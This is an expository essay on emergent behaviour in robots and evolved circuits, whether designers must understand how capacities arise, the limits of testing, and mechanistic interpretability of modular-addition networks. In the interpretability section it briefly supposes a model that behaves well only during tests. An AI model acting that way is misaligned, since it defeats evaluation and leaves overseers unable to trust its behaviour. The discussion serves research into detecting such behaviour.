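His own robots start with a handful of behaviours. They move in random directions, pick up a sample if they sense one while carrying nothing, and drop it when they sense the vehicle. When they meet an obstacle, they turn at random, which overrides their ordinary movement, as in Brooks's subsumption architecture. No component is designed to find clusters or plan a route home. The samples still end up at the vehicle, because a random walk in a limited space eventually reaches every point.

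"Eventually" may be a very long time. To find out where the time goes, Steels splits the total for n samples into the time eᵢ that a robot needs to find sample i and the time cᵢ that it needs to carry the sample back:

t(n) = Σ (eᵢ + cᵢ)

Steels simulated teams of 8 robots, then 16, and so on up to 256, collecting 100 samples, and averaged 50 runs for each size. Larger teams found the samples sooner because one of the robots was more likely to stumble on any given spot. But the time to carry a sample back didn't improve, because a loaded robot has to find the vehicle by its own random walk, however many other robots there are. So instead of adding more robots, Steels added a signal that spreads from the vehicle and weakens with distance. He wanted the robots to form a path between the vehicle and a cluster of samples, which would strengthen while samples remained and dissolve when they ran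 out.

Here the designer needs to know a lot about the forward problem. Steels had to work out which interaction produced the delay before he could choose a component that would remove the delay, but he did not have to know where the rocks were or write down a route.

A designer can also leave part of the work to the body. In *Interacting with the real world*, Pfeifer and Gomez describe a walking machine that has no motor or controller and goes down a slope on legs that swing under their own weight. Its builders put their effort into wide, curved feet, soft heels and arms that swing against the legs. Another robot, Stumpy, has two T-shaped beams on springy feet and motors at only two joints, but it can move forwards or sideways and turn on the spot. Its designers mostly needed to know mechanics.

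Pfeifer and Gomez conclude from such work that designers who want adaptive systems should aim for emergence, which they treat as a matter of degree. Even the robot with the distance controller has some, because behaviour always depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. The further the designer's commitments are from the behaviour itself, the more emergent it is. A target of 0.45 m is very close to the behaviour, while two thresholds and a forward speed are further away. Search fits this scale if we count only the commitments about how the robot should work, because a score for wall-following describes the wanted behaviour directly.

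Their examples give too little support to the claim about adaptiveness. The unpowered walker is about as emergent as a machine can be on their scale, but they say it works only on slopes of certain angles. A robot dog from Pfeifer's laboratory settles into a natural gait through its springs and flexible spine, but only if its feet can slide a little on the floor. In both cases the behaviour arises from interaction with the surroundings, so a change in the surroundings can remove it.

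Stefano Nolfi, a researcher in evolutionary robotics, accepts the principle but doubts that people can apply it by hand. He thinks a robot's behaviour results from so many rapid interactions between its controller, body and surroundings that a designer can rarely predict the effect of changing one rule. Dividing the behaviour into sub-behaviours doesn't solve this, because divisions that seem natural to an observer may not suit the robot's sensors and motors. But the same interactions can make a simple controller sufficient, if the right one can be found. He therefore uses artificial evolution to find both the division and the rules.

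### Building robots with a guarantee

Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal (2014) solved an inverse problem by calculation, an approach between Steels's trial and error and Nolfi's evolution. Termites build large mounds without a foreman, each responding to what others have already built. In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, small climbing robots cooperate in the same indirect way, but they build a structure that a person has chosen in advance.

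The user specifies the shape of a structure to be built from identical bricks. Before building starts, a program looks for one-way routes that would take robots from an entrance, across the whole structure, and out again. Every robot receives the same routes. Each robot then fetches a brick, climbs along a route, and compares the height of the stack where it is with the heights of the neighbouring stacks. If the heights meet certain fixed conditions, it lays the brick. Otherwise it moves on. The robots send each other no messages about the building, so each can detect what the others have done only from the bricks it encounters.

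The conditions rule out arrangements that would stop the work. A robot can climb only one brick at a time, so it must never create a higher step on a route. It also can't lower a brick into a narrow gap between taller stacks, so it must never leave such a gap to be filled later. Werfel and his colleagues prove that the robots will complete the requested structure whatever order they act in, although the order of the bricks varies from run to run. The researchers also built three robots, which assembled small structures in the laboratory.

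A guarantee is possible here but hard to give for gliders, probably because the finished building and the local rules can be described in nearly the same terms. A building is a list of stack heights, and the rules compare stack heights. The researchers also limited the problem. The program accepts only structures for which it can find suitable routes, and the proof assumes that robots carry out the rules correctly, so it doesn't cover a brick that falls off halfway. Within those limits, a user can request a new building without knowing how the robots' moves combine, because Werfel and his colleagues already worked that out in enough detail to prove the result for a whole family of buildings.

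### Search and the circuit that nobody designed

Designers can leave even the machine's body to search. Pfeifer and Gomez describe simulated creatures that evolve to push a large block. Each begins as a string of random numbers, some of which the program reads as genes. These control how a single cell grows, divides, forms joints and acquires neurons. The program lets the body grow, measures how far it pushes the block and breeds from the best performers. The experimenters specify the growth process and the score, but not how many limbs a creature should have or how it should use them.

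The best-known example of search producing something strange is the electronic circuit in Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with many small logic cells. Loading a string of bits into the chip sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it is connected to. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell apart two tones, one that switched on and off 1,000 times a second and one that switched 10,000 times a second. The output had to stay at a high voltage for one tone and a low voltage for the other.

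He restricted evolution to a 100-cell corner of the chip and provided no clock, which made the task much harder. An engineer would normally count clock ticks during each pulse of the tone. Without a clock, the circuit had to time the pulses using logic cells that respond within a few billionths of a second, whereas a pulse of the slower tone lasts 500,000 billionths.

The procedure began with random strings of bits. It loaded each string into the real chip, played both tones and scored the circuit by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. It built each new generation from the high-scoring strings, with some recombination and random changes. After several thousand generations, the output separated the tones almost perfectly.

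To find out which cells mattered, Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, a form of ablation, and kept the change whenever the circuit still worked. Fewer than forty cells were necessary. A few of these had no chain of connections through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked worse when he fixed them. They must have influenced their neighbours by a physical route that the wiring diagram leaves out, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Explaining the circuit therefore requires describing the voltages in the silicon rather than treating the chip as a set of logic gates.

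Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit in more detail. They could follow much of what happened in its feedback loops, but they did not fully explain how such fast parts distinguished such slow tones. A full record of the evolutionary run would not have provided the explanation, since it contains only bit strings and their scores.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the range the chip had experienced during the experiment, and deteriorated outside it. When Thompson loaded the same bits into another part of the chip, performance dropped, and he had to evolve the circuit further to restore it. The circuit was also unreliable on other chips of the same model. Manufacturers make such chips alike only in the properties that ordinary digital designs use, and this circuit relied on other properties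 as well.

The circuit did what Thompson's score rewarded, which was to tell two tones apart on one corner of one chip at the temperatures of one laboratory, so by his standard none of this was a malfunction. Pfeifer and Scheier note that evolutionary methods often leave designers less able to understand and control a robot. The same holds for this circuit, which Thompson could repair by evolving it further but not by redesigning the part at fault. In later experiments he tested each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, so that a circuit could score well only if it worked on all of them. He had to know that chips and temperatures were worth varying, which he had learned from the earlier circuit's failure, but he still didn't have to know how a circuit would work across all of them.

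## Whether designers need to understand how a capacity arises

Thompson evolved circuits without knowing how they worked, and people who build AI systems disagree about how far designers can take this approach. Part of the disagreement comes from not separating the problem of building a system from that of relying on it. A designer may be able to build a system without knowing how its capacities arise, but still need that knowledge before relying on it somewhere new.

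### The argument that designers can do without an explanation

This argument has four premises. The first three are about building a system that works, and the fourth is about finding out whether it does. If all four are true, a designer can produce a capacity and rely on it without explaining it.

Building a machine is easier than analysing one, as the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued in *Vehicles* (1984), using imaginary machines with a few sensors and motors. One design has a light sensor and a motor on each side. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the vehicle swerves away. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits it. Someone who saw only the movements might call the first vehicle timid and the second aggressive.

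Chialvo (2008), in *Emergent complexity*, quotes Braitenberg's comparison of inventing a machine with analysing one. Braitenberg writes that it is easy to create little machines that do tricks, and easy to watch everything they do, even when this goes beyond what their maker planned. He says it is much harder to guess their internal structure from outside, because the observer has to search for an answer while the inventor can work directly from the parts to their effects. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention, and added that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

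The "tortoises" that William Grey Walter began building in 1948 were real robots of this kind. According to LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering*, each had two miniature radio tubes, a light sensor, a touch sensor and two motors. A tortoise explored in dim light, drove towards a moderate light and veered away from a bright one. It also carried a lamp, and it jigged about in front of a mirror because the mirror was both an obstacle and a source of light that attracted it. Grey Walter remarked that the same behaviour in an animal might pass for evidence of some self-awareness.

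A designer, unlike Braitenberg's observer, can open the machine, but even a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to explain its behaviour. Brooks found this with his robots, and *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of Brown University course notes, makes the same point. Ross Ashby's Homeostat, a 1948 device that kept itself stable by changing its internal state, was also hard to analyse. It had so many possible states that, in Grey Walter's words, the experimenter could not identify its circuit at a given moment without "killing" and dissecting it.

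Analysis is harder than invention, even for the people who built the machine. But Braitenberg's inventor is content with whatever the machine turns out to do. A designer who needs a particular capacity has to work back from it to a mechanism that would produce it, which is also hard. Designers may also still need explanations, even though they are difficult to produce.

**Premise 2 is that nobody can design many interacting parts by hand.** Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, at the University of Sussex, proposed replacing hand design in robotics with artificial evolution. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), they argue that design is likely to get harder as the number of possible interactions between modules grows, and that this number rises much faster than the number of modules. Five modules can interact in 10 pairs, while twenty can interact in 190 pairs, and in more than a million groups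 if three or more modules can produce an effect together. To get the behaviour they want, designers must either solve a planning problem that is too large to compute or have a creative idea that nobody can turn into a method.

The Sussex group wanted to evolve neural networks and judge them by how well the robot behaved. With this approach, they write, "it may not be necessary to analyse how it works".

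Their count of interactions is a worst case, because a designer can decide which modules may affect each other. Jonathan Connell, who worked in Brooks's group, removed all internal communication between his robot's behaviours, as Brooks reports in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* (1990). This reduces interactions but can't remove them all. Two unconnected behaviours may still drive the same wheels, and when one moves the robot, the other's sensor readings change.

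The designer still has to know how to run the trials. Harvey and colleagues expected to run most trials in simulation, since testing every candidate on a real robot would take far too long. The designer therefore had to measure how the real sensors and motors respond, add noise throughout the simulation, and regularly check the evolved controllers on the real robot.

Rutkowska (1995), in *Can Development Be Designed?*, reports the evolutionary roboticists' view that hand design is feasible only at toy scale. The Sussex group's own first results were also small in scale, coming from simulated robots with a few touch sensors that roamed office-like spaces. The view has much better support now that developers routinely train large language models, whose billions of weights nobody could set by hand.

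**Premise 3: general methods with more computation beat built-in knowledge.** In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) draws this conclusion from 70 years of AI research. His main reason is the falling cost of computation. During a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of it, so building in what they know about the problem is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the cost halves every two years, say, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. A general method that can use all of it may then overtake the program with built-in knowledge.

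His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs built to capture how strong players think about a position.

By 2026, researchers were arguing about how broadly Sutton's lesson applies. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. She suggests that language models may be evidence against the lesson, because they rely on the scale of human data as well as computation. This is a good objection to the hard reading but a weaker one to the soft reading, since the engineers who trained these models did not have to work out the knowledge in the text and program it in themselves.

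Another doubt is whether the score measures what designers want. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) observes that success is easy to measure in all of Sutton's examples. A chess program that wins in an odd way has still won. In an ordinary workplace, people argue about what good work is, and any measure they adopt will probably be inadequate. More computation then makes a system better at satisfying the measure, which may not be what its designers wanted, and they can't tell from the score alone.

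Structure also continues to help when the amount of computation is fixed. *When will language models be good enough?* cites reports that recent models small enough to run on modest consumer hardware, when paired with well-designed software, are nearly as useful for agentic coding as the leading closed models of late 2025. Sutton could accept this, because he expects built-in structure to help for a while and then matter less as computation gets cheaper.

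Even if Sutton is completely right, his lesson only gives designers a reason to prefer search to direct construction when building a system. It leaves open whether anyone should study the system afterwards. A researcher can agree that nobody should write grammar rules into a language model and still want to know how the trained model handles grammar.

**Premise 4: testing can certify the result.** The argument depends mostly on this premise, because the others are about building. It is clearly true of some products of search. *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (Ronald and Sipper, 2000) mentions an evolutionary program that works out how to pack goods. How the program runs may be hard to follow, but anyone can check whether the goods fit in the arrangement it produces.

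A robot or a language model is different because it has to work on inputs that nobody has tried yet. Testers can only sample these. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

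For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if the true rate were 1%, 300 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time.

| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial a minute |
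|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 2 days |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | about 5.7 years |

The bounds in the table hold only if no trial fails. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A bound of 1% may be good enough for a character recogniser, and an afternoon of testing can establish it, but it is far too high for a failure that would kill someone.

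Simulation can make it practical to run millions of trials, but the rule also requires the trials to be independent draws from the conditions of use. The two-rule wall-follower with the larger corrections would pass 300 tests from a starting distance of 0.62 m, even though it swings forever from some other distances, because all 300 would repeat the same test.

Testing can also miss failures concentrated in a small share of uses. A system might pass three million tests under ordinary conditions but fail half the time under an unusual condition that accounts for 1% of its real uses. Its overall failure rate would then be at least 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the bound the testers calculated.

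Ronald and Sipper describe an even worse imaginary case. An engineer trains a neural network to recognise known troublemakers at the entrance to a city hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in laboratory tests but only 2.3% on its first day at the entrance, because the lighting there is different. The engineer eventually works this out but can't explain the failure in terms of neurons and weights, and can only retrain the network on location. More laboratory tests would have made the engineer more confident in the 98.5% figure without revealing the problem.

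Conditions of use can differ from test conditions even without a change as obvious as lighting. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* discusses work by the economist Joshua Gans on the errors that remain in large models. People tend to encounter these errors where they most need help, so they may find a model less reliable than its average benchmark score suggests. Businesses therefore have to test the model on their own work and keep people checking it.

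Testing in the real setting avoids much of the problem. The city could run the scanner at its own entrance for a month, with guards checking every result. The rule of three would then apply as long as the lighting and the crowds stayed similar. Testing can certify a system if failures during the trial are tolerable, the acceptable failure rate isn't tiny, and the conditions are stable. Otherwise, the argument supports building systems that nobody can explain but not relying on them.

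### The argument that designers need an explanation

The argument that designers need to understand how a capacity arises starts from the same gap between tests and use. Its premises are that systems will encounter conditions they were not tested in, that designers can predict what the systems will do there only if they know the mechanism, and that they cannot combine parts safely without that knowledge.

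A system will meet conditions that its tests left out. Even a change in the number of components can produce behaviour that the tests did not show. Chialvo describes a simulation of ants by the physicist Mark Millonas. At each step, an ant moves to one of the eight neighbouring points on a grid, influenced by the amount of scent at each, and drops a fixed amount of scent, which slowly evaporates. When there are few ants, they wander at random. Above a certain density, most of them walk along shared trails, although each ant still follows the same rule, so a test with only a few ants would not reveal the trails.

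Designers can sometimes avoid untested conditions by controlling the surroundings. Shakey's builders did this by using bare rooms and painted blocks, and factories do it for industrial robots. The premise that a system will meet untested conditions therefore doesn't hold for every system, though it does for one that moves through ordinary streets or accepts any text from the public.

**Premise 2: designers can predict what the system will do there only if they know the mechanism.** Ronald and Sipper illustrate this with two imaginary products. One is a cart that delivers mail by following a line painted on an office floor. The client gives vague instructions that the cart should visit certain areas on every round, never get stuck and leave people enough space to move around. The engineer turns these instructions into a track. The engineer can predict how the cart will behave on any given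 track from geometry and experience with such carts, so there should be no surprises.

The client is so pleased that he orders a robot to clear litter from the research offices at night. This time the engineer evolves the controller. In tests, the robot cleans up 72% of the items it finds, and the client happily pays. The engineer can offer only partial descriptions and educated guesses about how the sensors, motors and algorithms produce this result.

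The difference matters when conditions change. If the client moves a wall, the engineer can redraw the cart's track on paper and know beforehand whether the cart will get through. But if the cleaning robot has to work in another building or dispose of litter differently, the engineer has to evolve it again under the new conditions. A cleaning robot that collected 95% of the litter for reasons nobody knew would have the same weakness.

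The ant simulation provides some evidence that knowing the interactions helps designers. Two settings control how an ant responds to scent, roughly its sensitivity and the range of concentrations it can tell apart. A mathematical analysis of the model predicts the combinations of settings at which random wandering gives way to trails. In simulations across a grid of 48 combinations, the change occurred along the predicted line. A designer with this analysis could choose settings that produce trails without trying each combination.

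But the word "only" in the premise is too strong, because people often predict a whole system's behaviour from regularities they have observed in it. Brooks mentions that by 1990, physicists had a fairly complete account of just about the simplest chemical reaction, in which a deuterium atom replaces one of the two atoms in a hydrogen molecule. Chemists were already predicting how other substances would react before physicists had this account.

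Fromm argues in *Ten Questions about Emergence* that many details of individual software agents make no difference to the behaviour of the group, so a forecaster can ignore them. He doubts that anyone will predict exactly what such a group will do at every step, but thinks people can learn what kinds of behaviour it produces.

Chialvo also describes a sandpile model in which even complete knowledge of the rules may be less useful than such a regularity. Each square of a grid has a number for the pile's steepness there, and a new grain adds one to it. When the number rises above four, it drops by four and each of the four neighbouring squares gains one, which may set them off as well. Most grains have no further effect, but a few cause slides across the whole pile. Predicting what the next grain will do requires the state of every square as well as the rules. A record of many slides is enough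 to tell how often large ones happen, because the probability of a slide is inversely proportional to its size.

Regularities like this one are useful to a designer who needs to know how often something will happen, but it is hard to know when they will stop holding. Every observation of the ants below the density at which trails appear would support the rule that these ants never form trails. An observer could discover the change by trying higher densities, but predicting it requires either knowledge of how the ants interact or experience with similar systems that have gone through such a change.

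**The third premise is that nobody can safely combine parts without knowing how they interact.** Brooks came close to conceding this about his own method. In 1990, he wrote that nobody knew how well the available schemes for combining a robot's behaviours would scale up, and that no theorem showed they could do everything a designer might want. He also had no analytic tools for predicting the conflicts and other unexpected interactions that would arise when designers combined behaviours. His group was then building Attila, a six-legged robot with ten processors and more than 150 sensors, and many of these issues arose as they tried to work out how to program it.

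A small addition to the wall-following robot produces a conflict of this sort. With corrections of 0.05 m, its two rules make it settle between 0.40 m and 0.50 m from the wall. Suppose a designer fits an arm that sticks out, and adds a behaviour that overrides the other rules and moves the robot away from anything closer than 0.55 m. Tested alone, this behaviour works as intended, and the robot backs off and stops. Combined with the old rules, it moves the robot from 0.52 m to 0.57 m, where the old wall-seeking rule brings it back to 0.52 m, and the cycle repeats forever. A designer can predict this without running the robot by comparing the thresholds of 0.50 m and 0.55 m, but testing each behaviour separately would never reveal it.

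Animals have similar conflicts. Brooks notes that biologists observe "displacement activities", inappropriate behaviours that appear when an animal could reasonably do either of two conflicting things.

One answer to the premise is that engineers routinely combine parts they can't explain. For example, they rely on a chip's data sheet without studying its circuits. This works if the data sheet covers every way the chip can affect the rest of the machine. In Brooks's experience, robots don't meet that condition, since a choice as minor as the type of sensor had major effects on other parts of the system. Some cells in Thompson's circuit also affected others through routes that weren't in the wiring diagram.

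Designers can also combine parts by trial and error. Pattie Maes and Brooks had a six-legged robot learn to walk by coordinating its leg behaviours, with negative feedback whenever it fell over, so no designer had to foresee how the behaviours would conflict. This method is safe if nothing valuable breaks when the robot falls. If a combination's first failure would be a disaster, designers still need to know about the interactions beforehand.

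### Whether a full explanation is a realistic aim

Even if designers need an explanation of how a capacity arises, they may not be able to get one. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such explanations for trained networks by studying what their components do and how they combine to produce the networks' behaviour.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop treating mechanistic interpretability as the main route to understanding AI. They compare networks with other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, which nobody understands by tracing every small part. A large network contains so much information that any account short enough for a person to grasp may leave out too much. They recommend working from the top down, by studying patterns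 of activity across many neurons and learning to detect and change them.

The size of a network doesn't settle whether designers can understand how its capacities arise. Reading 100 billion weights at one per second would take more than 3,000 years, which makes it plausible that they can't. But a litre of air contains vastly more molecules than any network has weights, and a few quantities such as pressure and temperature are enough to predict much of its behaviour. The disagreement is therefore about whether networks can be summarised in some similar way without losing the details that matter for safety.

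Some interpretability researchers still think the full aim is realistic. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He cites progress in finding simpler circuits inside networks, and argues that understanding the mechanism is especially valuable when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it has learned to be helpful, or because it has learned to behave well during tests. Testers who see only its answers may be unable to tell which.

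In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe moving away from the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. They now prefer to start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might work and measure progress on a task with a checkable result. They are happy to ask the model a question if that works as well as studying its neurons.

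This concession is about what researchers can achieve soon, and it doesn't imply that designers can manage without looking inside. Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to study the network's internal activity, but at a larger scale. A drawback of the pragmatic approach is that it only shows that a method works on a checkable task. The method's users still have to ask whether that task resembles the situation they are worried about, just as the engineer should have asked about the lighting at the city hall.

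In *On Engineering and Emergence*, the computer scientist Jochen Fromm had proposed something between these positions for groups of agents and for cellular automata such as the Game of Life. He insists that nobody can master the engineering of a complex system without understanding it, but he thinks this understanding comes from treating the system as a small world with its own laws. Researchers form hypotheses about it, test them in repeated experiments, and gradually learn which patterns occur, such as gliders in the Game of Life. They can then build with those patterns. Fromm compares the resulting predictions to weather forecasts, which are good for tomorrow and roughly right for a season, but poor for the weeks between.

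For an engineer, this standard is more realistic than a complete account of every component, and it lets the amount of understanding depend on the job. Fromm thinks engineering such systems makes sense only if people can tell how unpredictable the systems will be and what kinds of behaviour may appear, even if nobody can say when or where.

### Parts, interactions and the limits of safe use

In these arguments, "understanding" has meant knowing what each part does, how the parts affect one another and the surroundings, or under what conditions the whole system can be trusted. One kind of knowledge doesn't guarantee the others. Brooks, for example, knew every module in his robots but could not foresee all the conflicts between them.

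The argument from search and computation is convincing about the parts, since someone can train a network to get a capacity without knowing what a neuron does. The argument from testing, however, depends on knowledge of the limits of safe use, because testers must know which conditions to sample and when the system has left them. Anyone who combines behaviours that must not fail needs to know how they interact, but often doesn't need to know how each part works internally. For example, comparing two distances was enough for the conflict over the robot's new arm.

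Designers can sometimes know the limits without a detailed model of the world. Brooks suggests defining a behaviour by the range in which certain sensor readings should stay. For wall-following, these might be the readings of three sonar sensors on the side facing the wall. The designer considers every situation that could have produced the current readings, and tries to prove that the robot's next action will keep the readings in range.

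This works even when the sensors are inaccurate. The compass on Connell's robot gave different directions for north in different parts of its work area. Nobody could predict the reading at a given spot without taking a similar compass there, but it was relatively easy to measure how large the errors could be. A proof that allows for the largest error holds at every spot, so the designer doesn't have to explain why the compass is wrong.

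Such a proof still needs some knowledge of what the robot does with its readings, but the maker of the evolved cleaning robot doesn't have that knowledge. The maker could promise that the robot will clear about 72% of the litter it finds in the offices where it was tested. To predict how it would do with a thicker carpet or larger cans, the maker would have to test it under those conditions or find out why it leaves the other 28%.

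## Explaining a capacity inside a trained network

Researchers can inspect a trained network more closely than Thompson could inspect his chip. They can record every internal value, change any of them and run the same input again. To explain a capacity, they form a hypothesis about what certain components do, interfere with them, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Removing, copying and tracing internal values

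The simplest way to interfere is ablation, which Thompson used when he held his circuit's cells constant one at a time. In a network, researchers set a neuron's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measure the change in performance. If performance drops, the neuron probably mattered for the inputs they tried, but they still don't know what it contributed. For example, disconnecting Allen's sonar would stop the robot from abandoning unreachable goals, but the sonar doesn't detect unreachable goals. The drop can also exaggerate a neuron's role, because later layers may work poorly when given a value they never received in training. If performance doesn't drop, the neuron may still have contributed before it was ablated, with another part of the network taking over afterward.

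Activation patching replaces some of a network's internal values with real values from another run. Suppose a network has learned to add modulo 5, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 5. Researchers run it on 3 + 4, which gives 2, and on 1 + 4, which gives 0. They then run 3 + 4 again, but give one group of neurons the values they had during 1 + 4. If the answer changes from 2 to 0, those neurons carried whatever distinguishes 1 from 3, and later layers used it. An ablation could only have shown that the answer went wrong. Patching locates the information for this pair of inputs, but it doesn't show how the network computes with it. If the answer stays at 2, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

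Both methods require researchers to choose which components to test. To build an attribution graph, researchers instead start from one prompt and one output and work backwards. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first train a substitute for parts of the model, made of "features" that each ideally respond to one recognisable thing. They then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the output, and draw the strongest influences as a diagram. The diagram can reveal a possible chain of steps that nobody had thought of testing. However, it describes the substitute, which never matches the original exactly, and it covers only one prompt. To confirm the chain, researchers have to interfere with its steps in the original model.

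### A network that adds by going round a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) comes close to a complete explanation of a small network that adds, though Neel Nanda later moved away from complete explanations as a goal. The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models. A transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, as well as ordinary neurons. This one had a single layer with four heads and 512 neurons. It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output their sum modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

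The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement "grokking".

To find the sum, the network places the numbers on a circle. For a modulus p and a whole number k, called the frequency, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/p. With p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. The number at 144° is 2, which is the sum of 3 and 4 modulo 5.

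The network adds the angles by combining sines and cosines. Writing w for 2πk/p:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then combines these two values to give each candidate answer c a score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine is never greater than 1, and this one equals 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores are:

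| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With a larger modulus, a single frequency doesn't clearly separate the right answer from the others. For p = 113 and k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and the answer eight places away scores 0.998. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If it gave them equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer eight places away about 1.4.

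This account fits the network well but not completely. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of each neuron's variation, but it fits the other 79 less well.

Ablations suggest that the unexplained part matters little. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss, a measure of error, rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. The neurons affect the output through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Blocking these raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The network therefore depends on the five frequencies, and the rest of its output is mostly noise. The abstract's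 claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm is fair for the outputs but too strong for the individual neurons. The task also has few enough possible inputs that researchers can check the explanation on all of them, which nobody can do for a language model.

The explanation also let researchers see the gradual change that preceded the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues measured how well saved versions of the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network gradually shifted from memorised answers to the circle method, while its results on new pairs stayed poor. These results jumped during the next few thousand passes, when a training rule that favours small weights removed what was left of the memorised answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown by arithmetic that steady progress could produce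 a sudden jump in a language model's score, and Nanda and colleagues observed something similar inside a network. However, they could measure the progress only once they knew the finished network's frequencies, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. They then trained a version whose attention was constant across inputs. This network also placed numbers on circles, but it didn't add their angles in the same way.

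Its method, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily. Its score for answer c is

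|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the centre is halfway between 1 and 7 and also halfway between 2 and 8, so the Pizza can't distinguish these pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10.

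The two accounts therefore predict different results when part of a network is removed. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the Pizza network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. When they did the same to the Clock network, its accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With three circles, the Pizza network was 91.4% accurate, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

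For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounts for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's output scores, while the Clock formula accounts for about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit with some noise. The unexplained remainder was mostly noise in the network of Nanda and colleagues, but here it was evidence of a different algorithm. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the percentage alone, but they can do so with an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results.

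Zhong and colleagues also found three extra circles in the Pizza network's numbers that were easy to see but hardly affected its answers. On their own, they gave 16.7% accuracy, against 99.7% for the three main circles. The network may have formed them early in training to compensate for the opposite pairs and later stopped using them. Anyone who looked only for circles would have counted all six as part of the explanation.

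Some features of the explanation carry over to other networks. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same results with other depths, random starting weights and prime moduli. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes a small set of frequencies in networks that process their inputs one after another. The number of frequencies varies more. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that this number was about half the modulus in simple networks without attention and far smaller in transformers. It proposes that the different circuits all implement one abstract algorithm.

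The account applies less well to other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the use of Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into frequencies, is specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a different signature in networks that multiply, a bias towards either sines or cosines. It predicts that exact analysis will be harder for many other operations.

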